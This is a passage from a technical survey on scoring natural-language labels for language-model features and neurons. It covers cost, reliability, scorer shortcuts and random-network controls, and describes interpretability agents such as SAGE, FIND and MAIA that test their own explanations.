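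Here **x** is a prompt, **i** a continuation written with the feature changed, **g** a normal continuation, and *p*(**z** | ·) the probability the scorer gives the label after reading the text. A strong enough change can make the subject model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

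As a check, they gave real features randomly chosen labels, which scored lower than the proper ones. They also found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores, which fits their argument that some features are easier to describe by their effects. The reputation feature, for instance, scored only 0.6 on detection.

Puri and colleagues call their version faithfulness. They multiply the activation by several factors, and a scorer judges what proportion of the continuations express the labelled concept:

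$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1-R_0}$$

**R** lists the proportions for the different factors, and *R*₀ is the proportion when the activation is set to zero. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the activation at zero and in 40% at the most effective factor, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Real scores are usually lower, and in Gemma 2 2B they averaged about 0.17 for features and 0.01 for neurons.

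The measure rewards labels that would help someone steer the model. It misses units that suppress a concept, because a concept that is already rare can't become much rarer. Puri and colleagues also don't check that the altered text is grammatical or makes sense. Intervention scores take more work to produce, since the subject model has to write new text for every feature.

### What the scores cost

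The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring each label on 100 passages with Llama 3.1 70B. The last column compares each measure with ratings by people, who judged 81 labels on a four-point scale across 700 passages. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the measure ranked the labels in the same order as the people did.

| Measure | Input tokens per label | Cost per 100,000 labels | Rank correlation with human ratings |
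|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | 0.60 (simulation overall) |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | as above |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | about $50 (400-million-parameter model) | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | not given | 0.34 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which the companies that sell access to the best closed models don't provide. Simulation also benefits more from a strong scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama for the same labels, but similar fuzzing and detection scores.

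At these prices, using detection to score labels for the roughly 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $70,000. Scoring them by simulation, one token at a time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost about $26 million.

Fuzzing matches the human ratings best and takes little compute, so it is an attractive default. But the raters judged how well a label related to a given passage, not how often the label would raise false alarms elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one measure. Fuzzing and detection are useful together because a label that scores much better on fuzzing than on detection probably names the right words without the right context.

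### Choosing the test passages and the scorer

The choice of passages matters as much as the scoring formula. Random inactive passages are too easy for a scorer to rule out, just as they are poor contrasts for an explainer. A harder test uses passages that don't activate the feature but do activate another one with a similar direction. For a feature about one kind of bridge, these might include passages about other kinds.

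The explainer and the scorer should also get different text. If they share passages, a label can score well by describing coincidental details of those passages. Splitting the text by article is safer than splitting it by passage, because passages from the same article often share names and a topic.

It also helps to use different models as the explainer and the scorer. A model that scores its own labels may interpret a vague phrase the same way it did when writing it, or repeat the mistake that produced the label. Studies often use one model anyway. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both jobs, and van der Ben and colleagues used one Gemini model to write most of their labels and score all of them.

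Delisle and Tan (2026) combined all three precautions in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Massive activations are extremely large values that some models produce in a few places. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activity along a single direction. Autoencoders often rebuild that direction from many features, and each training run uses a different set. Removing one of these features can badly damage the model's predictions, so such features dominate importance rankings. To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output.

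To find out whether this made the important features easier to label, they studied eight subject models. For each autoencoder, they took the 100 most important features and 100 random ones. The explainer was given up to 30 activating passages per feature, some with the strongest activations and the rest spread across four activation levels. The scorer judged up to 50 activating passages from separate articles, along with either 50 random inactive passages or up to 50 harder inactive ones. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote labels and tested the other's.

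Labels scored much lower when the negatives were harder. For random features from the ordinary autoencoders, with Qwen as the explainer, the AUROC averaged 0.79 across the eight models with random passages as negatives and 0.68 with harder ones. When the explainer and scorer swapped roles, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. About a third of the labels' apparent advantage over guessing therefore came from using easy negatives.

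The choice of explainer and scorer also mattered, as the results for GPT-2's most important features show. Each cell gives the AUROC without the remedy, then with it.

| Models | Random inactive passages | Harder inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.41 → 0.63 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

On GPT-2 with random passages, the remedy raised scores in both pairings, but the gain was about five times as large when Qwen explained as when Mistral did. With harder passages, the gain disappeared when Mistral explained. A study with only one pairing could therefore have reported a large improvement or none, depending on the pairing and the passages. The remedy also helped in both pairings on three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B with random passages, but it lowered the scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

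Swapping the models' roles doesn't show why the two rows differ, because it changes the explainer and the scorer at once. Mistral may write better labels for these features, or Qwen may be better at applying them. Separating these effects would require each model to score its own labels too, which would also show how much a model favours its own wording.

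## Testing whether labels and scores are reliable

On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan's remedy looked either very useful or useless, depending on which model wrote the labels and which passages the scorer read. A score may therefore depend more on how the test was set up than on how good the label is.

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as which of several similar passages they use. It is valid if a high score means the label accurately describes the feature. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, scoring a label by its word count would give the same result every time, but it wouldn't measure the label's accuracy.

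Researchers can test reliability by repeating the scoring. Validity is harder to test because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, features have no known correct labels, and different explainers often give the same feature contradictory labels. Researchers therefore test validity indirectly, for example by checking whether a high-scoring label predicts new cases, or whether labels for a network that has learned nothing get low scores.

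### How much scores change from run to run

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the same scoring pipeline many times, changing one choice at a time. Their subject models were Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They scored between 100 and 267 features in each condition by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer. They varied four choices:

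- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed text used to train the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random samples of ten passages, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

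$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance, σ²<sub>between</sub>, measures how much features really differ from one another. The second, σ²<sub>within</sub>, measures how much a single feature's score changes between conditions. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the coefficient is 0.75. Researchers usually call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. At zero, two scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for two different features, and estimates can fall slightly below zero.

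The table gives the coefficients for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

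Rewording a label made little difference to simulation or detection scores, so the scorer seems to respond to the label's meaning. This check is slightly biased toward finding stable scores, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. Changing the explainer affected scores more, though detection scores stayed fairly consistent. Drawing new passages reduced the consistency of simulation and purity scores the most.

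The labels changed much less than the scores. On three of the five draws, the explainer gave one Pythia feature practically the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The difference in scores must come from the passages. Getting similar labels from an explainer each time therefore doesn't show that their scores are reliable.

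Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder designs. According to their main text, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the design for under 7%. Their appendix gives 50% and 2%, but either way the draw mattered far more. The average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the designs, and from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. If two studies each use one draw, the difference between their average scores may reflect the draws more than the autoencoders.

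Part of the draw effect may be specific to this experiment. The five draws ranked in the same order on both subject models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The averages were also close across the two models, at 0.52 and 0.46 for the best draw and −0.12 and −0.13 for the worst. Independent sampling shouldn't make the same draw good for features in two unrelated models. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100.

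The ranking of features also changed, so the shifts in scores affect comparisons within a study as well as between studies. On Pythia-160M, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another slightly less than expected by chance, which would be an overlap of less than half a feature. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed the same. Anyone who selects features for closer study by their simulation scores on a single draw may be choosing almost at random.

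Differences in a feature's scores and labels between corpora are harder to interpret. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may respond to something that is rare on Wikipedia, in which case both scores are right. One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria and disease from three of the corpora and a label about computer viruses from GitHub code, with fairly high simulation scores on all four (0.69 to 0.88). Van der Ben and colleagues accept that such variation can be real specialisation but doubt that this explains all of it, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

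The low coefficients for fuzzing may reflect a fault in this version of the test rather than in the method. Average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up reached a median of 0.76. When a test barely works, its scores are mostly noise. Detection scores varied little between features. The typical spread on a single draw was about 0.05, which is how much one answer changes the score when there are ten activating and ten random passages. The low coefficient for detection across draws therefore means that the test couldn't separate the features, not that the scores varied widely from draw to draw.

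Repeating the scoring also can't show whether the same features would reappear if researchers retrained the autoencoder. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if another run's autoencoder had one with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In five subject models with massive activations, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

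Their remedy raised the proportion of the top 50 features shared across training runs to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion stayed between 44% and 68%. A label can therefore be accurate and score consistently but describe a feature that another training run would not produce.

### What a scorer can get right without the label

Even a stable score is not evidence about a label if the scorer could have reached it without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some standard test sets make this possible. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for a dictionary of GPT-2 Small features, the activating passages are each 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation falls on the ninth token in 91% of them. The markers therefore nearly always include the ninth token in these passages, but almost never in the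 inactive ones.

Answering yes whenever the ninth token had a marker scored 0.98 in balanced accuracy on 500 random features, compared with 0.84 for the language models that were given the labels. Neuronpedia didn't store the positions of the markers, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the markers in the inactive passages were in random positions instead, this rule would score 0.88, which is not clearly better than the language models. But another rule, which only counts the markers and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.97.

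The language models may not have used the shortcut. Each was tested on only 16 passages where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, but they rarely made the same mistake as the rule. Even so, 0.84 looks much less impressive compared with the score of a rule that ignores the label than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test sets list the five passages with the strongest activations first, then random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none elsewhere reached an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat higher than it would be on new data.

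Such a rule can succeed because the correlation has two parts:

$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here *r<sub>w</sub>* measures how well the predictions follow the true activations within passages, and *r<sub>b</sub>* measures how well the predicted passage averages follow the true ones. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that predicts one constant value for each passage has η̂ = 1, so the within-passage term is zero, but the rule can still score as high as η. On OpenAI's test sets, η averaged 0.288. A simulator could therefore beat GPT-4's score by recognising the right passages, without identifying which words are active.

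Chen also found evidence that scorers do use labels. The test used passages cut from ordinary web text at random points, so scorers could not use position as a clue. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.33 when given the real labels and 0.01 when given labels shuffled between features. An open model with 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.19 and 0.02. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, but its ranking of the features was similar (a rank correlation of 0.73). Using the stored passages may therefore inflate scores without greatly changing which features score best.

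### High scores for inaccurate labels

A scorer can read a label properly and still give it a high score when it is inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, all chosen from the roughly 0.6% that had scored at least 0.8.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The label's precision was the share of these that activated the neuron. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge which of them fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

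Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, meaning that about a third of the words that fit a label did not activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated the neuron did not fit its label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

OpenAI's scoring had missed these errors because it used only five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a proportion *p* of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the error is

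$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the test will miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. The label can then get a perfect score even though half of its predictions are wrong.

The comparison was a strict test of the labels because it counted any positive activation, however weak, while GPT-4 had written the labels from only the strongest activations. The labels' accuracy was also almost unrelated to their original scores (a correlation of −0.1), but this is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1.

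The researchers then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model used. In one task, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represented the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities.

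Replacing any single neuron didn't change the model's answer, so the researchers replaced groups of neurons. They chose the groups by GPT-4's labels, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had no more effect than random ones, though those with labels about numbers had somewhat more. The neurons chosen by activation had much larger effects, so there were groups that influenced the answer, and selecting by label had missed them.

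These results are for GPT-4's labels of single neurons in a model from 2019. Later work suggests that labeling neurons rather than features was part of the problem. Puri and colleagues, for example, found higher causal scores for features than for neurons. The scores for features were still low, so switching to features hasn't removed the gap between labels and causal effects.

### Random networks with high-scoring labels

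If high scores show that researchers have found what a network learned, an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. They made the random versions in three ways:

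- They replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average size and spread.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model.
- They used the model's weights from before training.

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so a word never had the same representation twice. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

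On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored noticeably worse than their trained counterparts, so how similar the scores are depends on the size of the model.

A network with random weights can have features with accurate labels because it still receives real text. It converts the word "blue" to the same list of numbers each time, and a recognisable trace of that list remains in later layers. An autoencoder can find a feature for that trace, and "the word blue" would correctly label it.

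Heap and colleagues make the argument more precise with a simple model. Suppose the input **x** is a sum of a few concepts, with strengths **z**, directions in the matrix *D* and some noise **ε**. Multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The result is still a sum of the same few concepts, but their directions are now given by *WD*. A real network also has non-linear steps, and in small experiments a random network seemed to make its input look even more like a sum of a few parts. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

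They did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. If *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *v*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features represent ideas that many words can express. It tended to stay lower in the random models. But high entropy alone isn't evidence that a feature represents an abstract idea, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy.

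Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have found something a trained model learned, but not that autoencoders fail to find anything of the kind. They want researchers to routinely include random networks for comparison. Their experiment shows that accurate labels can describe the text that goes into a network without explaining anything the network has learned to do with it. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since a label such as "the word blue" may be accurate. The evidence comes from one family of models.

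### How far better tests answer the criticisms

Showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activations addresses part of Huang and colleagues' criticism, but it raised Paulo and colleagues' scores only slightly. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled only from the 100 passages with the strongest activations, so their results don't show whether a wider or larger sample would also make scores more stable.

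Tests with harder negatives are more likely to catch labels that are too broad. When Delisle and Tan used harder negatives, their scores for random features fell but stayed well above guessing, so the labels did carry information. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar test with people. Each annotator read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then had to pick the one that activated the feature.

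For fuzzing, the markers need as much care as the passages. Chen proves that a rule which looks only at the markers has a limited balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the markers follow the same pattern in active and inactive passages and 1 if the patterns never overlap. When TV is 0, a rule that uses only the markers can do no better than guess. Chen worked out how to construct these tests but did not build them.

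Causal tests address the complaint that labels don't describe what a feature does. They could also help distinguish random networks from trained ones. A random network produces gibberish, so amplifying one of its features is unlikely to produce text that expresses the concept in the label. This is still a prediction, because Heap and colleagues compared only scores based on activations.

Labels based on a feature's effects did better than labels based on passages in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, but many still failed it. Van der Ben and colleagues see causal tests as complementing label-based scores, which are easier to compute for millions of features. They add that researchers still need to establish how reliable each kind of score is.

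### A checking procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a list of details that every study should report. The following procedure for a sample of features combines their advice with the controls from the other studies.

1. Score each feature on several independent draws of passages, keeping everything else the same, and calculate the ICC. Five draws would match the original experiment. Below 0.5, van der Ben and colleagues advise treating the scores with caution.
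2. Repeat the labelling with a different explainer. Changing the scorer separately is also worthwhile, since their study used only one.
3. Shuffle the labels between features and score them again. Also score the best rule that ignores the labels. The real labels should beat both.
4. Run the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the subject model. If its scores are just as high, they are not evidence that the features reflect anything learned.
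5. Report the corpus, how many passages the explainer saw and how they were chosen, the number of draws, and the exact version of the explainer.
6. Report how much each feature's score varies, as well as the average for the dictionary.

If the scores are noisy, averaging over several draws may help. When one draw has a reliability of ρ, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *K* draws:

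$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, ρ was 0.18. Averaging five draws would raise this to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. For simulation, ρ was about zero, so averaging would not help and the test would need to change.

The stability check also compares the top-ranked features from different draws, and it passes if they overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. This threshold is very low. With 239 features, top-ten lists can pass while sharing fewer than one feature on average, so it is better to report the number of shared features directly.

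Repeating the draws is practical on a sample of this size. The whole experiment on Pythia-160M, with five draws, took six hours and about 6,000 calls to a language model. The random-network control takes more computation because it requires training another autoencoder, but the same control can be used for every label in the dictionary.

Variation in a feature's scores matters most to people who use individual labels. The Pythia feature for algebraic equations had an average simulation score of about 0.26 over its five draws, but the individual scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Someone who saw only one score would probably trust the label if it was the highest and discard it if it was the lowest.

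## Letting an agent test its own explanations

Unlike a one-shot explainer, an agent can check whether the "don't stop" neuron also activates on "the bus stop". It can write that phrase, run it through the subject model, measure the activation and decide what to test next.

### One feature, from first guess to final label

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built such a loop for the features of sparse autoencoders, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in every role. One of their features comes from layer 23 of the language model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia's one-shot pipeline had labelled it as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE handles a feature like this in five steps:

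1. Propose rival explanations. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it. Passages full of "can't" would fit at least two ideas: the feature responds to any "n't" contraction, or only to "can't".
2. Write an input that separates the rivals. Another sentence with "can't" is no use, because both ideas predict a high activation. A sentence with "won't" is better, because only the broader idea predicts one.
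3. Measure. A program runs the sentence through Qwen and records the feature's activation. For "won't" it was zero.
4. Revise. GPT-5 accepts a hypothesis if the activations match its predictions, rejects it after repeated failures, and rewords it if it is partly right. If a result flatly contradicts the hypothesis, GPT-5 can keep it for the moment and try a different sentence. That is sensible here, because "won't" is an irregular contraction and might be a special case. A later test with "don't" also gave zero, which ruled out the broader idea.
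5. Stop when every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or when the turns run out. The final label was a detector for the "'t" in "can't", with moderate activations and some spillover.

If several hypotheses survive, SAGE keeps them all and treats the feature as polysemantic. For example, its label for a feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B has two parts. One is the word "amnesty", and the other is the group "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster". This may be an accurate account of a strange feature, or it may be a list of the words that GPT-5 happened to try, since an agent can only rule out explanations that it thinks of testing.

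### FIND and MAIA

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), from MIT, was the first systematic test of such agents. It used more than 2,000 small functions whose rules the researchers knew. An agent could enter an input and see the output, but not the rule. About 1,000 functions worked on numbers, about 1,000 worked on strings of letters, and the rest imitated parts of a language model.

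To imitate a neuron, the researchers chose a concept, such as road transport, and told the language model Vicuna-13B to answer 1 for words associated with it and 0 for others. The neuron's activation was

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers.

GPT-4, acting as the agent, investigated the road-transport neuron in four rounds. It began with six everyday words, and only "car" gave a high value (0.98). In the second round, "bicycle" gave 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing. In the third, "bus" gave 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing. In the last round, "motorcycle" gave 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" stayed near zero. GPT-4 concluded that the neuron responded to ground transportation vehicles.

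But a train is also a ground vehicle, and its low value was the only result that pointed to roads rather than ground transport in general. GPT-4 didn't use it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with a function whose output drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input passes 5.7. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but then reported that the drop happened between −6 and 0.

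Schwettmann and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 ten ready-made examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated, to find out how much the experiments helped. The table shows how often a second model, given GPT-4's description, picked the matching example out of three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence available to GPT-4 | Concepts, such as road transport | Relations, such as country to capital |
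|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ready-made examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Experiments did not improve GPT-4's explanations of concepts once it had the examples. Without the examples, it often failed to find the concept, because it started with words like "apple" and "dog", which gave it no information about a neuron for arachnids. Experiments helped a good deal with relations, some of which had exceptions that a fixed list of examples might not include. For instance, one function gave the capital of every country except those in Asia.

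Agents still missed many of these local exceptions, and Schwettmann and colleagues judged that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents built on Meta's Llama 2 often made up a function's output instead of running the function. These results are for 2023 models, and current models would probably do much better.

The same group then built MAIA, an agent for image models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). Their earlier system, MILAN, wrote a description from a fixed set of images. According to MAIA's project page, they moved on from this approach because one-shot labels are hypotheses rather than causal explanations, cover few inputs and are often imprecise.

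MAIA uses a vision-language model that writes short programs to call tools. The tools find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from text, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives the example of a neuron whose strongest images showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA's candidate explanations were facial expressions, chins and neckties. It then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's activation rose. Because the face stayed the same, the result was much better evidence for neckties than more photographs of formal events would have been.

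The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known and on real neurons in three kinds of image model. For the real neurons, they measured how well MAIA's descriptions predicted activations on new images. MAIA did better than the baseline methods, and its descriptions were often as good as human experts'.

MAIA also sometimes confirmed a first hypothesis that was wrong, or drew a conclusion from very little evidence. To reduce this confirmation bias, the researchers had a separate instance of the language model summarise the experimental results. MIT CSAIL adds that the quality of MAIA's tools limits its performance. For instance, if the image editor adds a bow tie but also changes the face, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the tie.

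Researchers still use this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) replaced MAIA's GPT-4 model with newer ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts and requires it to give its conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Splitting neurons and searching for features

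Several later systems apply the loop to language models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) targets polysemantic neurons. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the passages that most strongly activate a neuron, then splits those explanations into separate conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round, and a simulator picks the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

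On average, this produced about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The count depends partly on the clustering, and the meanings can overlap. For example, one Llama neuron got separate labels for the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), for towns linked to notable institutions, and for towns anywhere in the world, a label that covers the other two.

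Splitting can also lose a meaning. The first explanation of another Llama neuron was that it responds to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". After splitting and clustering, the six final labels were all about code symbols, comments or faulty code, and none was about calculation.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, combines two loops, one of which refines explanations. For each hypothesis about a feature, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the activations. It ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and how much the activations differ between the two groups of prompts.

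The other loop searches for features to explain. A user supplies prompts in labelled groups, such as one group per language. A program tests whether each feature's activations are higher in one group than in the rest, corrects for running thousands of tests, and discards small differences. A language model then screens the remaining features. For five language families, the statistical search returned 8,353 candidates in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model, and the language model kept 69.

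The best check on this search used a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day working out by hand how the model closes quotation marks, and identified four neurons. The automated search found two of them in under two minutes. One of the neurons the search missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it didn't distinguish the groups of prompts. The search therefore depends on people choosing groups that differ in the right way.

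Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tested some explanations by causal intervention. Before one test, Gemma continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. When they amplified a feature that the agent had linked to Spanish, the name changed to Carlos and the university to the University of Costa Rica. The result supports the explanation, but such tests are optional and don't affect the ranking.

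### How large the gains are

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot labelling software. Their agent could test hypotheses, amplify features, and score its own explanations as it went. The table shows their result alongside those of the three systems above. The SAGE figures are averages over the twelve layers Han and colleagues tested.

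| Study | Subject models | Baseline | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20B; 10 features in each of four layers | Neuronpedia's one-shot pipeline, also with GPT-5 | New sentences that activate the feature: 30% → 59%. Correlation with true activations: 0.64 → 0.71 | Measured activations for the sentences; a simulator for the correlation |
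| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B; 200 neurons in each of four layers | The same system without the rewriting rounds | Correlation up by about 0.05 on Llama, 0.06 to 0.10 on Gemma and 0.10 on Qwen | A simulator built on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Gemma 2; 60 to 1,600 features, depending on the explainer | A one-shot label from the same explainer | A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet | Average rank on seven measures |
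| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma 2 2B; 27 features | Delphi | Average score: 83.8% → 81.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5 for detection and fuzzing, plus an embedding score |

To get the 59%, Han and colleagues gave a language model only the label and asked it to write sentences that should activate the feature. A sentence counted if it reached at least half the highest activation in the original ten passages. This shows that SAGE's labels identify real triggers more reliably, but not that they identify all of them. If a feature responded to both "can't" and "cannot", a label that mentioned only "can't" could still score 100%.

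Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because each one-shot label was ranked against up to four refined labels. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time, which is close to the results for Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label ranked first for 37% of the features, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. If the loop often stopped early, there would be fewer refined labels and the expected percentage for them would be below 80%, so a direct comparison between the one-shot label and the agent's final choice would be more informative.

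One of the seven measures, a version of fuzzing, also looks faulty. A program highlights one or two random words in an activating passage, and a language model judges from the label whether those words caused the activation. The label gets credit for each yes. But random words are usually the wrong ones, so an accurate label should usually get a no.

The agent still improved some individual labels. A one-shot explainer had labelled a Gemma feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French. Prompts that should have activated the feature according to the one-shot label activated it no more than the controls did, while prompts for the best refined label activated it much more than the controls did.

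That label came from the second round. In the third, the agent wrote a similar label whose test prompts activated the feature slightly less than the controls did. Parkhamchuk and Payne also saw their agent reach a correct explanation, continue working and finish with a worse one. An agent should therefore keep its best label so far, which may not be the latest.

### Which features benefit

Testing most clearly improves labels that were too broad, as with "can't" and the French feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also identify excessive breadth and neglect of polysemanticity as the main problems with automatic explanations. An agent can correct a broad label with one well-chosen counterexample. In another of Han and colleagues' cases, a feature for thread-locking code did not respond to a sentence about turning the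 lock on a door.

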